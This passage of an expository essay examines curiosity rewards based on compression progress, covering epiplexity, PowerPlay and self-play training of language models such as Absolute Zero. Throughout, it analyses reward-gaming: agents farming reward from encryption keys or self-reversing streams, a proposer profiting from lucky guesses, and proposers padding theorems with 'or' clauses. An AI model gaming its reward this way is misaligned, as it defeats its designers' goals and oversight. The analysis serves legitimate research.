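|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The second term's value for P* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer. If the best program for a million bits of data is 20,000 bits long and leaves 600,000 bits to encode, the epiplexity is 20,000 and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000. For a secure generator's output, almost all of the total is time-bounded entropy.

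Even if a short rule produced the data, an observer who has no time to run it has to find shortcuts, and describing these can take many more bits than describing the rule. In Conway's Game of Life, a rule that fits in a sentence determines how the black and white cells on a grid change at each step. Applying the rule a thousand times shows what the grid will look like by then, but someone without time for that has much more to learn, such as how to recognise the recurring shapes, how fast they move and what happens when they collide.

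The researchers measured this effect in elementary cellular automata, which are even simpler. Each cell in a row holds a zero or a one, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify a rule, so there are only 256 of them. The researchers took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens, the units of data that language models process.

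Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the original row reappears 48 cells further along. The models learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they couldn't distinguish the final rows from noise. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly as training continued, and the measured epiplexity was high. The results differed this much even though the three programs were practically the same length and ran for the same time.

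These measurements also show roughly how much curiosity reward such data would bring. One of the paper's two methods of estimating epiplexity uses the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. This area is the total number of bits the finished model saves over its earlier versions on the data they had to predict. It is close to the reward for compression progress, but leaves out the penalty for the model's own length. By this estimate, a neural compressor would keep getting reward from rule 54 for much longer than from rule 15 or rule 30.

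Reward from rule 54 can also end abruptly. In another experiment, the researchers compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that worked through the intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity grew as they learned more about the moving shapes. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. The total description length and the epiplexity both fell sharply. A curious agent would get one last large reward at that point and then have nothing more to learn from the rule. The researchers consider such a collapse uncommon, and expect more computation to reveal more structure in most natural data.

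An agent that wrote the generator could reach that point immediately. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that a market simulator's output can teach a learner a great deal, but that its epiplexity can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. In Schmidhuber's scheme, the agent's history includes its own actions, and therefore any code it has typed. A compressor that can run this code needs to store only the starting row and the number of steps. The agent must have had enough time to run the program once, because that is how it made the data. So the agents that can learn slowly from self-made automata are mainly those whose compressors can't or don't run programs.

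The agent can make such data more instructive by withholding part of the input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* tests this with four steps of rule 30 on rows of 32 cells, hiding some of the starting cells from the model. The models learned to narrow down the hidden values from the output they had already seen, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. In an easier test, a table of probabilities generated sequences of 512 symbols, and the models saw only part of the table. They learned to use the visible entries and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. The program that generated the data did not estimate anything, so the models had learned a method that the program did not contain.

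Rearranging existing data can have a similar effect. The researchers trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final board position first. When the moves come first, the model can easily work out the final position. When the position comes first, the model has to infer how the players might have reached it, so the data is harder to predict but has higher epiplexity. The researchers then trained both sets of models to judge which side was ahead, and the models first trained on position-first records did better. On chess puzzles, the two sets did equally well.

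Data from simple rules can also be useful for tasks unrelated to those rules. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate language models on different elementary cellular automata and tested them on reasoning problems and on predicting chess moves. Models trained on complex automata did better than those trained on uniform or periodic ones, and often better than those trained on highly chaotic ones. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) replaces the fixed rule with small neural networks that generate many different worlds. Training on these worlds before ordinary text made language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters learn up to 1.6 times faster and reduced their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6 per cent. Simpler automata helped most with computer code, and more complex ones with mathematics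 and web text.

An agent that studied these automata would not be farming, because farming is defined as collecting reward from data that teach nothing about the rest of the world. But neither the reward nor epiplexity distinguishes useful structure from useless structure. The researchers who introduced epiplexity stress that a model can learn a great deal from data with high epiplexity without becoming any better at a particular task.

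More data from the same source usually bring diminishing returns. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* derives that when a model's loss falls as a power of the amount of training data, with exponent β, the total learnable structure grows as the dataset's size to the power 1 − β. If β is 0.3, doubling the dataset multiplies the structure by about 1.6. An agent that keeps one automaton running would thus learn less and less from each additional row, even before it discovered the rule.

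### Predicting the next breakthrough

An agent has to decide what to generate before it knows how much it will learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber study how well past progress can guide this choice. They write Kʳ(x) for the time-bounded complexity of the string x with a limit of r steps. Kʳ(x) starts near the length of x, because a program that prints x directly is fast, and eventually falls to K(x) as r increases. For a million binary digits of π, Kʳ(x) is about a million when there is only enough time to print the digits, and falls to perhaps a thousand once there is time to compute them. A string is deep if Kʳ(x) keeps falling even at very large r.

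To apply this to an agent, they join a new object to the partly compressed history and study the curve for the two together. Self-made data can fall under any of their three cases. To a limited observer, an encrypted stream looks random, a record of a cellular automaton has its own pattern, and a revealed key makes the stored stream easier to describe.

The curve shows which programs exist, whether or not a learner could find them. For a pseudorandom megabyte with an unknown seed, Kʳ falls to about 2,128 bits as soon as r allows a few milliseconds of computation, although no real learner could find that program. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that most practical systems may not reach the curve, but assume that a well-calibrated one stays close to it. That assumption fails completely for encrypted data, though it may be reasonable for many other kinds.

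Their main theorem concerns an agent that has studied a string for some time without a breakthrough. They prove it using models of the string, which are sets of strings that include it. A description of the string consists of a model and a number that picks the string out of the set. Adding one bit to the model's description normally halves the set and shortens the number by one bit, so the total length stays the same. A breakthrough occurs when a more complex model shrinks the set by more than this.

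Let m be the complexity of the model at the last breakthrough, and t the complexity up to which the agent has searched since. The difference t − m is the stagnation length. The probability of another breakthrough is then

2^(−(t − m) + O(log n)),

where n is the length of the string and O(log n) stands for a correction of at most a constant times log n.

The proof works by counting strings. If the last breakthrough comes at model complexity m and the final description has k bits, the remaining k − m bits contain no pattern and can take almost any value, so about 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ strings fit. Only about 2ᵏ⁻ᵗ strings have another breakthrough at complexity t or later. The ratio is 2^(−(t − m)), so each additional bit of stagnation halves the chance of further progress. After 30 bits of stagnation, the chance would be about one in a billion without the correction. But the correction is an unspecified constant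 times log₂ n, and log₂ n is about 20 for a string of a million bits, so the result is informative only after stagnation well beyond 20 bits.

The theorem converts stagnation length from model complexity into running time using the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any function a program can compute, so a few more bits of stagnation can correspond to more time than any physical computer will ever have.

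The expected progress also depends on which strings the agent is likely to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider three priors. The length prior treats all strings of the same length as equally likely. The algorithmic prior gives each string the probability that a randomly typed program would output it, which favours strings with short programs. The speed prior also penalises long-running programs.

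For example, if an agent has searched models of up to 200 bits, its best description may still have 1,000 bits. Under the length prior, a further breakthrough would save only about two bits on average. Under the algorithmic prior, the expected final description is halfway between 200 and 1,000 bits, so a breakthrough would save about 400 bits. A breakthrough is also about 800 times as likely as under the length prior, so the expected progress is about 160,000 times as large. Under the speed prior, expected progress is practically zero, because programs with enormous running times have almost no weight. Under both the length and algorithmic priors, progress becomes exponentially less likely as stagnation continues.

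In their experiments with real running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber took each output that several programs could produce and recorded how its shortest known program changed as they allowed more steps. They used three systems:

- In 2-tag systems, each step removes the first two symbols of a word and adds new ones at the end, depending on the first symbol removed. Here they ran about 120 million sets of rules, with a combined length of up to 13 symbols, always starting from the word "aaa".
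- Rule 110 is an elementary cellular automaton that can in principle carry out any computation. They ran it on a ring of 512 cells from every starting pattern of up to 25 bits, and stopped when a row appeared for the second time.
- In the minimal programming language Brainfuck, they ran every program of up to 11 instructions.

In all three systems, the average remaining progress fell towards zero as the time since the last improvement grew. The speed prior gave less pessimistic results than in the theory, especially for rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly. The experiments make it less likely that the trend depends on impossible running times. But the programs tested were tiny, and the researchers found the shortest ones by exhaustive search, which a learning agent can't do with a history of millions of bits.

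### What to generate next

The rule of staying with whatever recently produced progress almost entirely ignores how large that progress was. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that practical methods, by contrast, often rely on its size. An agent that went by size would return to the encryption box because it had once earned nearly eight million units there. An agent that went by recency would also return at first, but if its compressor was a general method, it would soon notice that new keys no longer produced progress and move on. If the compressor was a stored program, every key would count as a recent breakthrough, so the agent would have no reason to leave.

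The theorem assumes that strings come from one of the three priors. An agent that builds a box with a timer violates this assumption, because it can arrange for a stream to stagnate for a week and then become compressible at a time it chose. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect mature agents to judge data partly by content, for example by learning that mathematical proofs tend to reward continued study while noisy data don't. An agent could also learn that encrypted streams with a reveal scheduled for noon tend to become compressible at noon.

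An agent may not be able to keep finding new kinds of pattern indefinitely. In *Position*, an earlier version of their argument, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) warn that synthetic data may allow some initial learning and then yield little more. They believe that natural phenomena like living things and the weather have structure at many scales, so each discovery reveals further puzzles. Some artificial objects, such as the Mandelbrot set and the Game of Life, seem to share this property. But nobody has worked out which conditions guarantee it, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber call for research on how to build environments that have it. The existing mathematical guarantee is also weak. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that learnable structure can grow without limit as data get longer, but it ensures only logarithmic growth.

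If the patterns don't have to be useful, however, the supply never runs out in principle. The agent can write each bit as whichever value its current compressor rates as less likely. Every bit then has a predicted probability of at most one half, so the compressor needs at least eight million bits to encode a stream of eight million. Yet the stream follows a short rule, because running that version of the compressor and reversing its predictions reproduces every bit. A new version that includes this rule can shorten the stream to almost nothing, which earns the agent nearly eight million units. The agent can then repeat the process with the new version.

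This scheme needs no secret and no outside randomness, and it pays even when the compressor is a general method, because each stream requires a rule that the old version lacks. The agent can even write the rule into its history beforehand. The current version still can't use it, since the agent would reverse whatever it predicted. (The argument applies to compressors that predict one bit at a time. For any other compressor, the counting argument guarantees that some string of each length resists it, and "the first such string" is a short description, although finding that string could take very long.)

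The agent's learning algorithm has to be able to discover the rule. A small neural network trained on video would probably never learn that a stream reversed its own earlier predictions, but a compressor that can store and run copies of its older versions might. Each new version also has to run its predecessor, so the streams become slower to make and decode with each round.

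## When making patterns is the intended behaviour

Schmidhuber designed his theory to reward invention as well as discovery. An agent that keeps inventing rules for its own data is therefore behaving as he intended, though it looks broken if its designer wanted a scientist. He groups painters, musicians, dancers and pure mathematicians with physicists because all of them "try to create new but non-random, non-arbitrary data" with regularities that nobody yet knows. A physicist builds an apparatus whose output follows an unknown law of nature, while a composer writes music whose regularities may exist nowhere else. Both earn reward when they, or their audience, learn to compress the result.

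### A drawing with a short description

*Driven by Compression Progress* includes a drawing of a butterfly and a vase with a flower. Schmidhuber constructed it with a simple procedure based on a fractal pattern of circles, so very few bits can specify it. Most viewers know circles well and soon notice that the curves fit together, but few can say exactly how. A second figure shows the construction. Viewers who understand it can replace a long list of curves with a short procedure, and Schmidhuber says they tend to appreciate the drawing more. After hundreds of failed attempts, he found it "extremely rewarding" to discover the regularities that made the drawing possible.

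The drawing and its construction plan resemble an encrypted stream and its key. In both cases, someone makes data with a hidden short description and then reveals the description. But a viewer can make progress compressing the drawing before seeing the plan, whereas a secure stream stays incompressible until the whole key is revealed. The failed attempts also suggest that few simple circle patterns look like a butterfly, while any random number can serve as a key. These differences don't affect the reward, which depends only on the number of bits saved.

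Schmidhuber writes that good art deepens the observer's insight into "this world or possible worlds", so he doesn't require the patterns an artist makes to hold anywhere outside the work. Several of his later systems also invent their own problems.

### Two modules that bet against each other

Schmidhuber's first curious agents tried to predict every detail of their next observation, such as all the pixels of an image. His 1997 technical report *What's Interesting?* and the later *Exploring the Predictable* describe a system that could ask about anything a program can check. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) gives the example of asking whether storage cell 15 will contain the value 5 if a certain program runs until it executes a special interrupt.

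Two modules, the "left brain" and the "right brain", play a game:

1. One module proposes an experiment, in the form of a program, and bets on its outcome.
2. The other module declines the bet or accepts it by predicting a different outcome.
3. If the second module accepts, the system runs the program and checks the result.
4. The winner gains one unit of reward and the loser loses one.

Some experiments act on the outside world, but others only change the system's internal storage, which Schmidhuber counted as part of the environment. A bet about storage cell 15 can therefore involve data that exist only because the modules computed them.

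The modules gain little by proposing trivial experiments, because they predict the same outcome and so have nothing to bet on. They also avoid experiments whose outcomes neither can predict reliably. Running a program takes time, which lowers the reward per unit of time, so they favour surprises that are quick to produce.

These rules make the cipher exploit difficult. The winner of a bet gains one unit whether the bet concerns one bit or a megabyte, so revealing a key can't earn millions of units at once. A module that keeps losing bets on encrypted data can learn to decline them. And since one module's gain is the other's loss, the pair can't accumulate reward together. But the rules don't direct the modules towards the outside world, and they could keep betting about storage cells as long as they could surprise each other.

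Schmidhuber lists this system among those that collected external reward faster because of their intrinsic reward. In 2005, Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson built a related system that evolved models together with tests of them, though its models and tests were less general.

### PowerPlay

The betting modules developed more complex skills in stages, but they had no guarantee against forgetting earlier ones. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a system with such a guarantee. PowerPlay repeatedly searches for the simplest problem that its current problem solver can't yet solve. Each candidate program in the search has three jobs:

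1. It invents a task.
2. It modifies the solver.
3. It demonstrates that the old solver fails at the new task, while the modified solver succeeds at this task and all earlier ones.

The first candidate to succeed determines the new task and the new solver, and the search begins again. The new task may also be to solve an old problem using less time or storage.

PowerPlay passes or fails each candidate instead of adding up saved bits, and its search favours candidates that are quick to find and check. In one version, a program of n bits gets a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of a time limit, which doubles whenever all the candidates fail. With a limit of about a million steps, a ten-bit program may run for about a thousand.

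At first, even copying an input to the output counts as a new task. Such tasks stop qualifying once the solver can copy inputs in general. But PowerPlay might go on inventing trivial tasks forever by storing the solution to each one in an unused part of the solver. Schmidhuber replies that the solver will eventually run out of storage and have to reuse its code. He expects reuse to begin much earlier on many architectures, because tasks that build on existing code are often easier to find. A second version of PowerPlay also gives each solver s a cost, for example

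cost(s) = l(s) + α · Σ (t_T − r_T).

Here l(s) is the solver's length, t_T is the time it needs for task T, r_T is the credit for solving that task, and α is the weight given to time relative to length. The sum covers all tasks so far. PowerPlay accepts a change only if it lowers the value of the whole expression by more than a set amount.

These rules allow a cipher puzzle. A candidate could encrypt a random number, set the task of recovering it, and store the number in the solver. The new solver would then succeed at a task that the old one fails. But in the first version, the puzzle would count for no more than learning to copy an input. It would also require a program that contains the cipher, so PowerPlay would normally try many simpler tasks first.

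Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tested the idea on two kinds of task in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*. In the first experiment, a small neural network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. PowerPlay picked a point pseudorandomly and required the network to give it the opposite of its current label. This closely resembles the scheme in which an agent writes data by reversing its compressor's predictions. PowerPlay spent about half its search time simplifying the network. The boundary between the two labels started as a straight line and became increasingly curved as the network learned more labels, none of which described anything outside the experiment.

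In the second experiment, a recurrent network moved a small viewing window over a photograph of Lugano. Within eight hours on an ordinary PC, it solved 340 tasks of its own. Of these, 273 made the network simpler or more efficient, and 67 were new sequences of window movements. The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task. Learning a new skill changed only 2.9 connections on average, so new skills relied heavily on old ones.

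However, the standard for a new skill was low. PowerPlay chose some input numbers for which the network did not stop running within the time allowed, then changed a few connections until it did. Whatever internal state the network reached became the correct answer for that task. The 67 skills show that PowerPlay can keep adding tasks without forgetting old ones, but not that the tasks are useful. Srivastava and colleagues did not test PowerPlay on tasks it had not made itself. They hypothesised that a system that had played for a while would learn users' tasks faster, but left this to future work.

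### Experiments with a yes-or-no answer

The system that Herrmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 returns to the idea of predicting a single answer. One network, the controller, invents experiments, and another, the model, predicts their results:

1. The controller writes the connection weights of a third network, which is the experiment.
2. The model reads these weights and estimates the probability that the answer will be "yes".
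3. The experiment runs, either acting in the environment or only computing internally, and stops with a "yes" or "no".
4. The model trains on the result, and the controller receives reward for how much the model's estimate has changed.

If p is the estimated probability of "yes" before training and q is the estimate afterwards, the reward is proportional to the information gain

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

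If the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the gain is about 1.08 bits. If it rises only from 0.5 to 0.55, the gain is about 0.007 bits. The controller therefore gets little reward from experiments whose outcomes the model already predicts correctly or can't learn to predict. A penalty for every time step also favours short experiments.

As with the 1997 bets, the size of the data no longer matters. Even if the model's estimate rises from one in a thousand to near certainty, the gain is only about ten bits. If an experiment takes no outside input, the model is given everything that determines the outcome. There is no secret key to reveal, and the result can be hard to predict only because of the computation it requires.

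Herrmann and colleagues tested two parts of this design separately. In the first test, an agent moved through a two-dimensional force field towards a goal, receiving 100 units of reward for reaching it and losing 0.1 at every step. The curiosity reward was the model's prediction error, which they considered sufficient because the environment contained no randomness. Over 30 runs, the curious agent reached the goal more often per step than an agent that ran random experiments. Without a curiosity reward, the agent usually never reached it. As the model improved, the controller invented longer experiments despite the penalty for each step. These results are good evidence that self-invented experiments can help with an outside task, at least when they take place in the same environment.

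The second test used only thought experiments, which were small recurrent networks with no input from an environment. Over 20 runs, the information gain declined steadily after a short initial phase, and the experiments became slightly longer. Herrmann and colleagues point out that some decline was inevitable, because each new experiment was a smaller share of the model's growing training data. They didn't test whether the thought experiments helped with anything else.

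They also argue that curiosity rewards only slightly distort an agent's external goals. An agent earns nothing for discovering the same thing twice, so in a fully learnable world, its intrinsic reward eventually becomes negligible compared with its external reward. That argument doesn't cover an agent whose compressor treats every new key from an encryption box as a discovery.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber wrote in 2026 that getting a system to generate new tasks that lead to continued progress was still an open problem. They doubt that competition between several agents avoids the problem, because each agent must still guess which tasks it could learn from.

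### Mathematics and cipher puzzles

If a mathematician's self-made problems deserve reward, critics have to explain why a cipher puzzle doesn't. One explanation is that what a mathematician learns transfers to other problems. A theorem can shorten many later proofs, while a key decodes only the data encrypted with it. The same idea gives a test for any agent. Let D be some data from elsewhere, and let C(p, D) be the number of bits a compressor p needs to encode it. The agent's learning transfers to D if

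C(p_old, D) − C(p_new, D) > 0.

The first encrypted stream may pass this test, because an agent that learns how a cipher works can use that knowledge whenever it has the key to other data encrypted the same way. After that, it learns nothing about other data from each further key. The test therefore counts against repeating the puzzle, but not against studying ciphers. It would also count against spending years multiplying random numbers and recording the products, which few people would call mathematical research even though all the results would be correct.

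Learning from some self-made data clearly transfers to other tasks. For example, language models trained first on complex cellular automata became better at predicting chess moves. PowerPlay's heavy reuse of connections is weaker evidence, because it shows only that learning one self-made task helps with the next.

The choice of D affects the test's result. Schmidhuber concedes that one can always design outside tasks that don't benefit from self-made ones, and that self-made tasks may even slow the search for a solution. Transfer can also take a very long time. Number theory had few practical uses for centuries before modern cryptography came to depend on it, so it might have seemed almost worthless if tested on data from an earlier period. A new theorem that fails the test today may still prove useful, though a random key almost certainly won't.

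Many people happily solve cryptograms and sudokus, which are self-made and teach them little about the world. This weakens another explanation, suggested by the commenter who proposed the AES game, that people don't enjoy cipher puzzles. Tastes also depend on what people know. Schmidhuber notes that listeners who have studied twelve-tone music tend to appreciate Arnold Schönberg's work more than those who haven't. Someone who could decrypt data as easily as others follow a melody might enjoy ciphers too.

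Human taste can still be a useful filter. The OMNI framework uses language models, which have learned from human writing, to judge which tasks are interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that this works in practice. But they argue that people and machines differ in what they know and how they learn, so a task that teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing, and vice versa. A filter based on human taste might therefore reject cipher puzzles, but it might also reject data a machine could learn a lot from.

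Critics can also say that the outcome is not what the designer wanted. This depends on the designer, since someone who wants an artificial composer wants it to make its own data. Schmidhuber offers a clearer standard when he writes that the real goal of many cognitive systems is "to solve externally given problems", and he justifies curiosity partly by its ability to speed this up. An agent that spends its time on a hundredth random key fails by that standard because the key doesn't help with any other problem, so this objection is again about transfer.

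Schmidhuber also recognised that a system's inventions might be unwelcome. In his PowerPlay paper, he advises against letting a general version of PowerPlay run uncontrolled on a computer network, possibly with access to physical devices, and warns that its curiosity may sometimes conflict with human intentions.

### Wireheading and Chaitin's omega

In the forum discussion of the AES game, one participant thought wireheading was a huge unsolved philosophical problem and doubted that Schmidhuber had to answer objections based on it. A commenter accepted that the game isn't wireheading but saw a similarity, because in both cases someone optimises a measure that turns out to be a poor approximation of what they want.

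The AES game resembles wireheading but fails at a different point. Wireheading breaks the link between reward and compression progress. In the AES game that link holds, but compression progress no longer serves the purpose for which the designer chose to reward it. The game is therefore a counterexample to the claim that compression progress always indicates something worth learning. In a later discussion, a commenter linked the encryption box to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure that normally accompanies something good may stop doing so when someone maximises it.

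One participant also questioned Rayhawk's argument, suggesting that pseudorandom generators might be much less interesting than short mathematical descriptions of complex things, such as Chaitin's omega. Omega is the probability that a program made of random bits eventually stops. For a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, it is

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p that stops and |p| is the program's length in bits.

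The first n bits of omega are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits ever stop. One such program could search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. Knowing whether this program stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture. A few thousand bits of omega could therefore answer many questions in mathematics, which is partly why people find the number fascinating.

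Yet an agent would earn almost no compression progress from omega's digits. Omega's definition is short, but it doesn't give a way to compute the digits. Any program that prints the first n bits must be nearly n bits long, and even the best possible compressor could save at most a fixed number of bits, however many digits it received. In principle, an agent could use the digits to find shorter programs for the rest of its history, but the time required grows faster than any computable function of n.

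If omega is more interesting than a pseudorandom stream, the example counts against Schmidhuber's theory. The formula gives millions of units of reward when the seed of a long stream appears and almost none for the same number of omega's digits. An agent could still earn reward from proofs about omega, since these can have patterns that it doesn't yet know.

### Human curiosity and machine goals

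Looks points out that Schmidhuber uses compression progress to explain human curiosity, art and humour, which implies that a machine with the same drive might reproduce them. The cipher objection can challenge this explanation of human behaviour, the choice of compression progress as a machine's goal, or both.

Because people can't run modern ciphers in their heads, their boredom with encrypted data is weak evidence for or against the explanation of human behaviour. Schmidhuber proposes a better test, in which people try to predict sequences with hidden patterns and report how rewarding they find their progress. Their enjoyment should be greatest when their predictions improve fastest, and should disappear once the predictions are perfect.

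Such an experiment could also use a cipher simple enough for people to apply mentally. Some participants would receive a key that explains only one sequence, and others would learn a rule that also applies elsewhere. The key and the rule would save the same number of bits. If people clearly preferred the more general rule, the formula would be leaving out part of human curiosity. Some evidence for a related theory comes from Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who found in 2005 that a measure of how much observations change an observer's beliefs explained some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier approaches. But they did not study whether people enjoyed what they looked at.

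None of this settles whether compression progress is a good goal for a machine, whose designer may care only about what it learns. Compression progress could be a useful reward for a simple agent, such as one exploring a force field, even if the theory is wrong about people. If the theory is right about people, compression progress could still be a bad goal for a more capable machine. For example, if people ignore encryption boxes only because they can't decrypt the output in their heads, a machine with the same drive and a cipher program might spend nearly all its time using them.

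## Language models that set their own training problems

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on problems that the models wrote for themselves. The model receives reward as the proposer for writing problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and as the solver for solving them. These systems come closest to a practical test of farming, because the researchers also score the solver on tests that the model didn't write.

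The proposer's reward is related to compression progress, but it usually depends on how often the solver currently succeeds. If the solver gets a problem right only some of the time, it can probably learn something by practising, so the success rate serves as a forecast of progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish compression progress from learning progress, which is improvement on any chosen objective and ignores the model's length. The solver-success reward differs even more from compression progress because it doesn't measure improvement. If the solver practised one kind of problem for a week and still succeeded half the time, the proposer would keep earning the same amount for it, while a reward for compression progress would have fallen to zero. However, each problem earns less than about one unit, so no single trick can earn millions of units as a revealed key does.

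### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models without any human-written problems. Every problem comes from a program, an input and the output that the program returns for it. In one of their examples, the program replaces each number in a list according to a small table (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0 and 4 stays 4) and adds up the results. The list 1, 2, 3 therefore gives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The system makes three types of problem from such material:

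- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any input that gives the right output counts, so the list containing only 4 is as good an answer as 1, 2, 3.
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short message from the proposer, and writes a program. Further pairs, which it hasn't seen, test whether the program is right.

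Training repeats the following steps:

1. For deduction and abduction, the proposer reads six earlier problems and writes a new program and input that should differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and the message.
2. Python runs the program to obtain the output. The system rejects programs that fail, use a forbidden module or return different outputs in two runs.
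3. The solver attempts the problem eight times, which gives a success rate s.
4. The proposer receives its reward for s, and the solver receives one unit for a correct answer.
5. Both rewards update the same model.

The proposer's reward for a valid problem is

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

The reward for a problem is 0.875 if the solver gets it right in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 if it gets it right in seven. Zhao and colleagues wanted to favour moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver rarely solves.

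The proposer also earns a reward when the solver succeeds by luck. Suppose the output is a number from 0 to 3 that the solver can't work out, so it guesses at random in each of its eight attempts and is right about a quarter of the time. The proposer's expected reward is then 0.75 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.65, where the second term accounts for the chance that all eight guesses fail. This is close to the highest average reward possible at any success probability. Running each program twice excludes true randomness, but not a pseudorandom generator whose output the solver can't compute in its reasoning. The forbidden modules include those for random numbers and cryptographic hashing, but a proposer could write a simple generator in one line. The problems that Zhao and colleagues describe are more ordinary, such as manipulating text or finding a run of numbers with a given sum.

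### Results on outside tests

The main experiments used two versions of the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, one general and one specialised in code. Training began from a single program that returns its input unchanged and lasted 500 steps, each with 64 problems of every type for each role. Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems written by people. The table shows average scores in per cent before and after training for these two models and three others.

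| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, general | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, code | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, code | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, code | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

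The code version of Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model with 7 billion parameters, which had practised on 57,000 human-written problems and scored 48.6. The gains in mathematics are the most informative result, because the Absolute Zero models had practised only on short Python programs. Models that other researchers had trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics. Practising on self-made problems can therefore improve a model's performance on other kinds of problems.

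The model made about four fifths of this gain by practising on whatever problems it wrote when asked, with no reward for the proposer role. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver in the general 7-billion-parameter model, the overall score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's instructions lowered the score more, to 43.8, perhaps because the new problems became less varied.

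Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined what the trained models had learned. They let the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters attempt each test problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models beat the original ones with few attempts, but the original models did slightly better with many, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that training mainly made the models more likely to give answers they could already reach. That still counts as learning when measured by compression, because raising the probability of a right answer from 1 to 50 per cent shortens its encoding from about 6.6 bits to one. But it may also mean that the original model's abilities limit the gains.

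### Drift towards complicated problems

Absolute Zero's proposer wrote harder problems as training went on. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction problems from different stages of training and found that the success rate was lower on the later ones. The reward should produce rising difficulty, but some of the increase may come from needlessly complicated code. When Zhao and colleagues compared the proposer's programs with the solver's programs for the same tasks, the proposer's scored 0.27 points higher on average on a measure of code complexity. They concluded that the proposer often made code "appear more convoluted". The difference is small, and untangling convoluted code can be useful practice.

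A much longer experiment gives stronger evidence. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to get a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In each round, the model, called the solver, made eight attempts at every target. For each target still unsolved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem, and the solver practised on that too. The proposer earned 1 − s, but nothing if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. Another copy of the model, the Guide, rated each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward was multiplied by this rating.

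Without the Guide, the proposer began producing far more theorems at a suitable difficulty after about four million model outputs, but their form had changed. More than 80 per cent had conclusions containing "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one part, so a proposer can probably adjust how often the solver finds a proof by adding parts, without adding any mathematics worth learning.

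Bailey and colleagues compared four versions of the system with ordinary practice on the targets alone:

- The full system did best. A curve fitted to its results predicts that it would eventually solve 67.1 per cent of the targets, about 7 points more than ordinary practice.
- Without the Guide, the prediction was 65.5 per cent. The gap is modest, since the fitted limits can shift by about 1.1 points, but the full system was ahead throughout training.
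- When the proposer stayed as it was at the start, results were worse than in both of these versions but still better than ordinary practice. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem this proposer could write, so fewer and fewer were useful.
- When the proposer saw no targets and had no Guide, the solver did no better than with ordinary practice, although the proposer supplied many theorems at a suitable difficulty.

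The last version comes close to farming. The proposer kept finding the kind of problem it was rewarded for, but these problems didn't help with any others the researchers measured. When the proposer could see the targets but had no Guide, farming was only partial, because the self-made theorems still helped.

The Guide depends heavily on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and instructed the Guide to give lower scores to theorems with those flaws. These instructions blocked the tricks the proposer had found so far. The Guide didn't learn during training, and Bailey and colleagues expect harder targets to require one that does.

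### Repetition and false agreement

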